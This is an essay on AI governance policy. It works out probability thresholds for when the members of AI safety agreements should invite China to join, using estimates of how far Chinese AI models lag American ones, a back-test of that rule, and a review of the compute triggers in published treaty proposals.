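If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the members should act when the probability reaches 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. At that probability, four in five invitations would be unnecessary, and avoiding one miss would just offset them. Members can settle the ratio without putting a price on a disaster by asking how many unnecessary invitations they would accept to avoid one miss.

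The formula assumes that an invitation always prevents the damage from a miss, but China might refuse, or join and change little. If an invitation prevents only a share r of the damage, the threshold becomes A / (A + rM). With r at one half and A and M unchanged, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. But a refusal also avoids much of the harm of a false alarm, because the members give little away, and this lowers the threshold back towards 20%.

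### A worked forecast

Suppose a repair programme needs a four-month head start, so the forecaster wants the probability that China's lag in general ability is under four months. Five estimates are available:

| Estimate | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| CAISI, V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index, between trend lines | 6 |
| Epoch AI, average for Chinese models since 2023 | 7 |
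| Epoch AI, average for open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 |

Treating the errors as ratios works best, because a lag estimated at four months could easily be eight but can't be negative. The forecaster takes the natural logarithm of each estimate, then the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. The mean corresponds to a lag of 6.0 months, and the standard deviation is 0.26, so the estimates typically differ from 6.0 months by a factor of about 1.3.

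If that were the only uncertainty, the chance of a lag under four months would be only 6%. But the estimates share methods and data, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. We can estimate the size of that shared error from four past forecasts. Schmidt's two to three years was about 2.1 times the lag at the time, the 2023 forum post's "year or two" was too long by a factor of about 1.3, Sacks's three to six months was about two-thirds of the average lag, and *AI 2027* was right. The typical error across the four is a factor of 1.6, or 0.46 as a logarithm. Combining the two sources of error gives √(0.26² + 0.46²) = 0.53, or a factor of 1.7, so the true lag has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 3.6 and 10.2 months.

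The probability of a lag under T months is Φ(ln(T / 6.0) / 0.53), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The last column repeats the calculation for hacking, using three lag estimates: four months from CAISI, five and a half months from the midpoint of UK AISI's range, and about four months for GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview.

| Line | General ability, spread of estimates only | General ability, widened for past errors | Hacking, widened |
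|---|---|---|---|
| under 4 months | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| under 6 months | 49% | 49% | 73% |
| under 8 months | 86% | 70% | 88% |

Widening raises low probabilities, lowers high ones and leaves those near the middle unchanged. Here it changes the decision by raising the probability from 6%, well below the 20% threshold, to 22%, just above it.

The result for general ability is too close to rely on. The open-weight average is the weakest of the five inputs, because it compares open models with closed ones rather than China with America. Without it, the chance of a lag under four months falls to 14%. The newest reporting also suggests a longer lag. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months in late November, as Chinese developers faced export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If nine months became the central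 estimate, the chance of a lag under four months would be 6%. The result for hacking is more robust, and justifies an invitation even if a miss is only one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

Four past forecasts, made with different methods, are a very small sample. Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months is a useful check on the factor of 1.6, since always forecasting seven months would have been wrong by up to a factor of two.

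### What to offer at each level

The costs depend on what the members offer, so different offers call for different levels of evidence. The ratios below are illustrative:

| Level of inclusion | How much worse a miss is than a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Warning channel | 50 times | 2% |
| Exchange of basic information | 10 times | 9% |
| Shared testing | 4 times | 20% |
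| Binding limits with inspection | equal | 50% |

A warning channel requires so little that an excluded power's capability hardly matters in deciding whether to include it. The United States and China have already agreed to set one up, though they still have to define what counts as an incident.

At the next level, *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the two countries tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models are. This would prepare for later verification and help each government judge how close the other is to dangerous systems. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggested a similar order for the September talks, in which each side would share its worries about loss of control before they discussed slowing down.

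Shared testing needs a method that both sides can use without exposing secrets. UK AISI and CAISI set a precedent between allies when they jointly assessed Kimi K3. Chinese testers could start with a public benchmark and an open-weight model, so neither side would learn anything about the other's unreleased models.

Binding limits need a far higher threshold. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would pause development for five years. Each would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. A false alarm would mean years of lost progress and foreign inspectors in American data centres, so 50% seems reasonable.

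But members who wait for strong evidence before negotiating may find that inspection has become too expensive. In Gan's example, deterring a cheating follower takes 2.7 times as much monitoring if the follower has as much compute as the leader. The 18.9-month pause would last 25.5 months if both countries matched each other's safety research and could verify it, or 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause couldn't begin. None of these pauses comes close to five years. The members should therefore apply the 50% threshold to the rival's forecast position on the date inspections could start, which may be two years away, rather than to its position today. They can also prepare before any trigger is met. IFP wants the US government to fund test sites for verification hardware, build one fully verifiable data centre, and use the dialogue with China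 to prepare verification measures.

### The back-test

When a trigger such as "Invite China when its lag is under six months" would have taken effect depends on how the lag is measured. On public benchmarks, it would have been January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Business Today (2026), reporting on Stanford's AI Index, dates R1's brief match with the best American model to February. On CAISI's overall measure, China still had not met the condition in May 2026, when V4 Pro was eight months behind.

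GLM-5.2 came closer to meeting the condition. Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026, a lag of six months and five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, the model it matched, on 11 December 2025. CAISI described the two models only as similar, so the comparison is too imprecise for five days to matter, yet a rule applied literally would have depended on them. The same report put the lag in hacking at about four months, which clearly met the condition.

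The decision rule gives a different answer from the literal one. The table uses only the factor of 1.6 for past errors, since each row has one estimate:

| Date | Evidence | Lag in months | Under six months? | Probability that it was under six | Act at 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 | 14 | no | 3% | no |
| January 2025 | R1 against o1 on public benchmarks | 4 | yes | 81% | yes |
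| May 2026 | CAISI, V4 Pro overall | 8 | no | 26% | yes |
| July 2026 | CAISI, GLM-5.2 overall | 6.2 | no | 48% | yes |
| July 2026 | CAISI, GLM-5.2 hacking | 4 | yes | 81% | yes |

The members would most have wanted warning of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 with hacking scores close to Mythos Preview's. The literal rule, applied to CAISI's hacking results, would have given five weeks' notice. That is too short to arrange much, since four months passed between the agreement in Beijing and the talks in New York. The probability rule would have prompted an offer in early May, 15 weeks before GLM-5.3, even though the best official estimate was then eight months. UK AISI rightly cautioned about forecasts of this kind, writing that its measured gap could not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's leap.

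The test makes the rule look better than it should, because the factor of 1.6 comes partly from forecasts made after the first two rows. With a six-month line and a 20% threshold, the rule calls for an offer whenever the measured lag is below about 8.8 months. Epoch AI's average since 2023 is seven months, so the rule would have called for an offer during much of the time since R1. With a threshold this low, members might as well make a standing offer of shared testing. A trigger is more useful for more demanding levels of inclusion, where the threshold is high enough for the rule's result to change with the measured lag.

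With those corrections, a trigger for shared tests of hacking could read as follows. Three named testers measure each leading Chinese model within 60 days of its release, on benchmarks they set in advance, and report how many months earlier an American model reached the same level. If the median result is below nine months, the members invite China within 30 days. The offer stays open for two years, whatever later models score.

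The last sentence prevents an offer from appearing and vanishing with each release. If the lag grows, the members should not withdraw a seat, since they would lose their best source of information about when the lag shrinks.

### Trigger conditions in published proposals

Several published plans for AI agreements contain a numerical condition, usually based on the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews some of them, including proposals by Bilge, by Miotti and Wasil, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, and by the campaign group PauseAI.

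| Proposal | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | over 10^22 operations | monitoring |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | over 10^24 operations | prohibition |
| Bilge | over 10^23 operations | only a joint international laboratory may train the model |
| Bilge | over 2.5 × 10^25 operations | prohibition |
| Miotti and Wasil | over 10^24 operations | only a multinational consortium may train the model |
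| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | risk above a "tolerable" level | only a joint international laboratory may build the model |
| PauseAI | includes models expected to exceed GPT-4 | restrictions |
| IFP | automated AI research passes a threshold, not yet set | companies shift resources to safety or to spreading existing AI |

All of these conditions govern what developers may do, not when to admit a state, so they can serve only as a starting point for an inclusion trigger. If members had used the thresholds as triggers, the results would have varied as much as the lag did. DeepSeek had passed 10^23 and 10^24 by December 2024 with its V3 model, at about 3 × 10^24. But Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, is 1.5 × 10^25, which is still below Bilge's upper limit.

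The thresholds also differ in how easily anyone could check them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in about a week. That would be hard to detect, since 16 chips fit in a cupboard. A treaty also has to name the chips it tracks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) analyses only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary graphics cards could be used to break the rules.

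IFP's proposal is closest to a trigger for a particular danger, and it has the advantage of targeting what developers do with their models instead of how they trained them. But IFP hasn't set the threshold and wants careful analysis before anyone does. IFP made the proposal in response to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for the ability to slow automated development.

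Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a treaty between the NATO states and China that caps training compute, and asks what condition should raise the cap. Most proposed limits are meant to end eventually, and a rival is more likely to accept limits if it knows what would lift them. An invitation to binding limits should therefore say what would lift them, along with the terms for joining.

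### How a trigger can go wrong

A rival that wants a seat can inflate its scores on public tests. Private benchmarks are a good defence, and inflation does limited damage when the rival gains only a warning channel or shared tests of public models. It is a bigger risk for binding limits, where a country might exaggerate its capabilities to get better terms.

Hiding ability is more dangerous. A developer can keep its best model private, or it can release a weakened version, as Moonshot openly did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *The Closing Window* concludes that there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return. If that is right, no trigger can be trusted on its own. Compute offers a partial check, because a country that gains many more chips while its public models don't improve is probably holding something back. A sudden end to open releases is another warning sign. Either sign should raise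 the forecaster's probability, even if the measured lag hasn't changed.

The leader can also distort the result. A government that wants to keep a rival out can make the gap look wider by comparing the rival with unreleased American models. American companies can unintentionally shorten the measured lag by holding models back, and scaling01 suspected in July that this was part of why Kimi K3 looked close. The rule should therefore specify which American models count, and outsiders can check only released ones.

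The most serious objection is that a capability trigger rewards racing. If a country gets a seat by coming within six months of the leader, a country eight months behind has a reason to speed up, and so does any third country with ambitions. China's first nuclear test brought it offers within weeks, and other governments surely noticed.

For AI the added incentive is probably small. Chinese developers already have strong commercial reasons to catch up, and a place in a testing network is worth little compared with the sales a better model brings. The incentive would grow if inclusion brought access to advanced chips, because the countries that raced hardest would get the chips and could use them to race faster. Members can avoid this by leaving export controls out of the offer. They can also tie the benefits of membership to safety conduct, which a country can improve at any level of capability.
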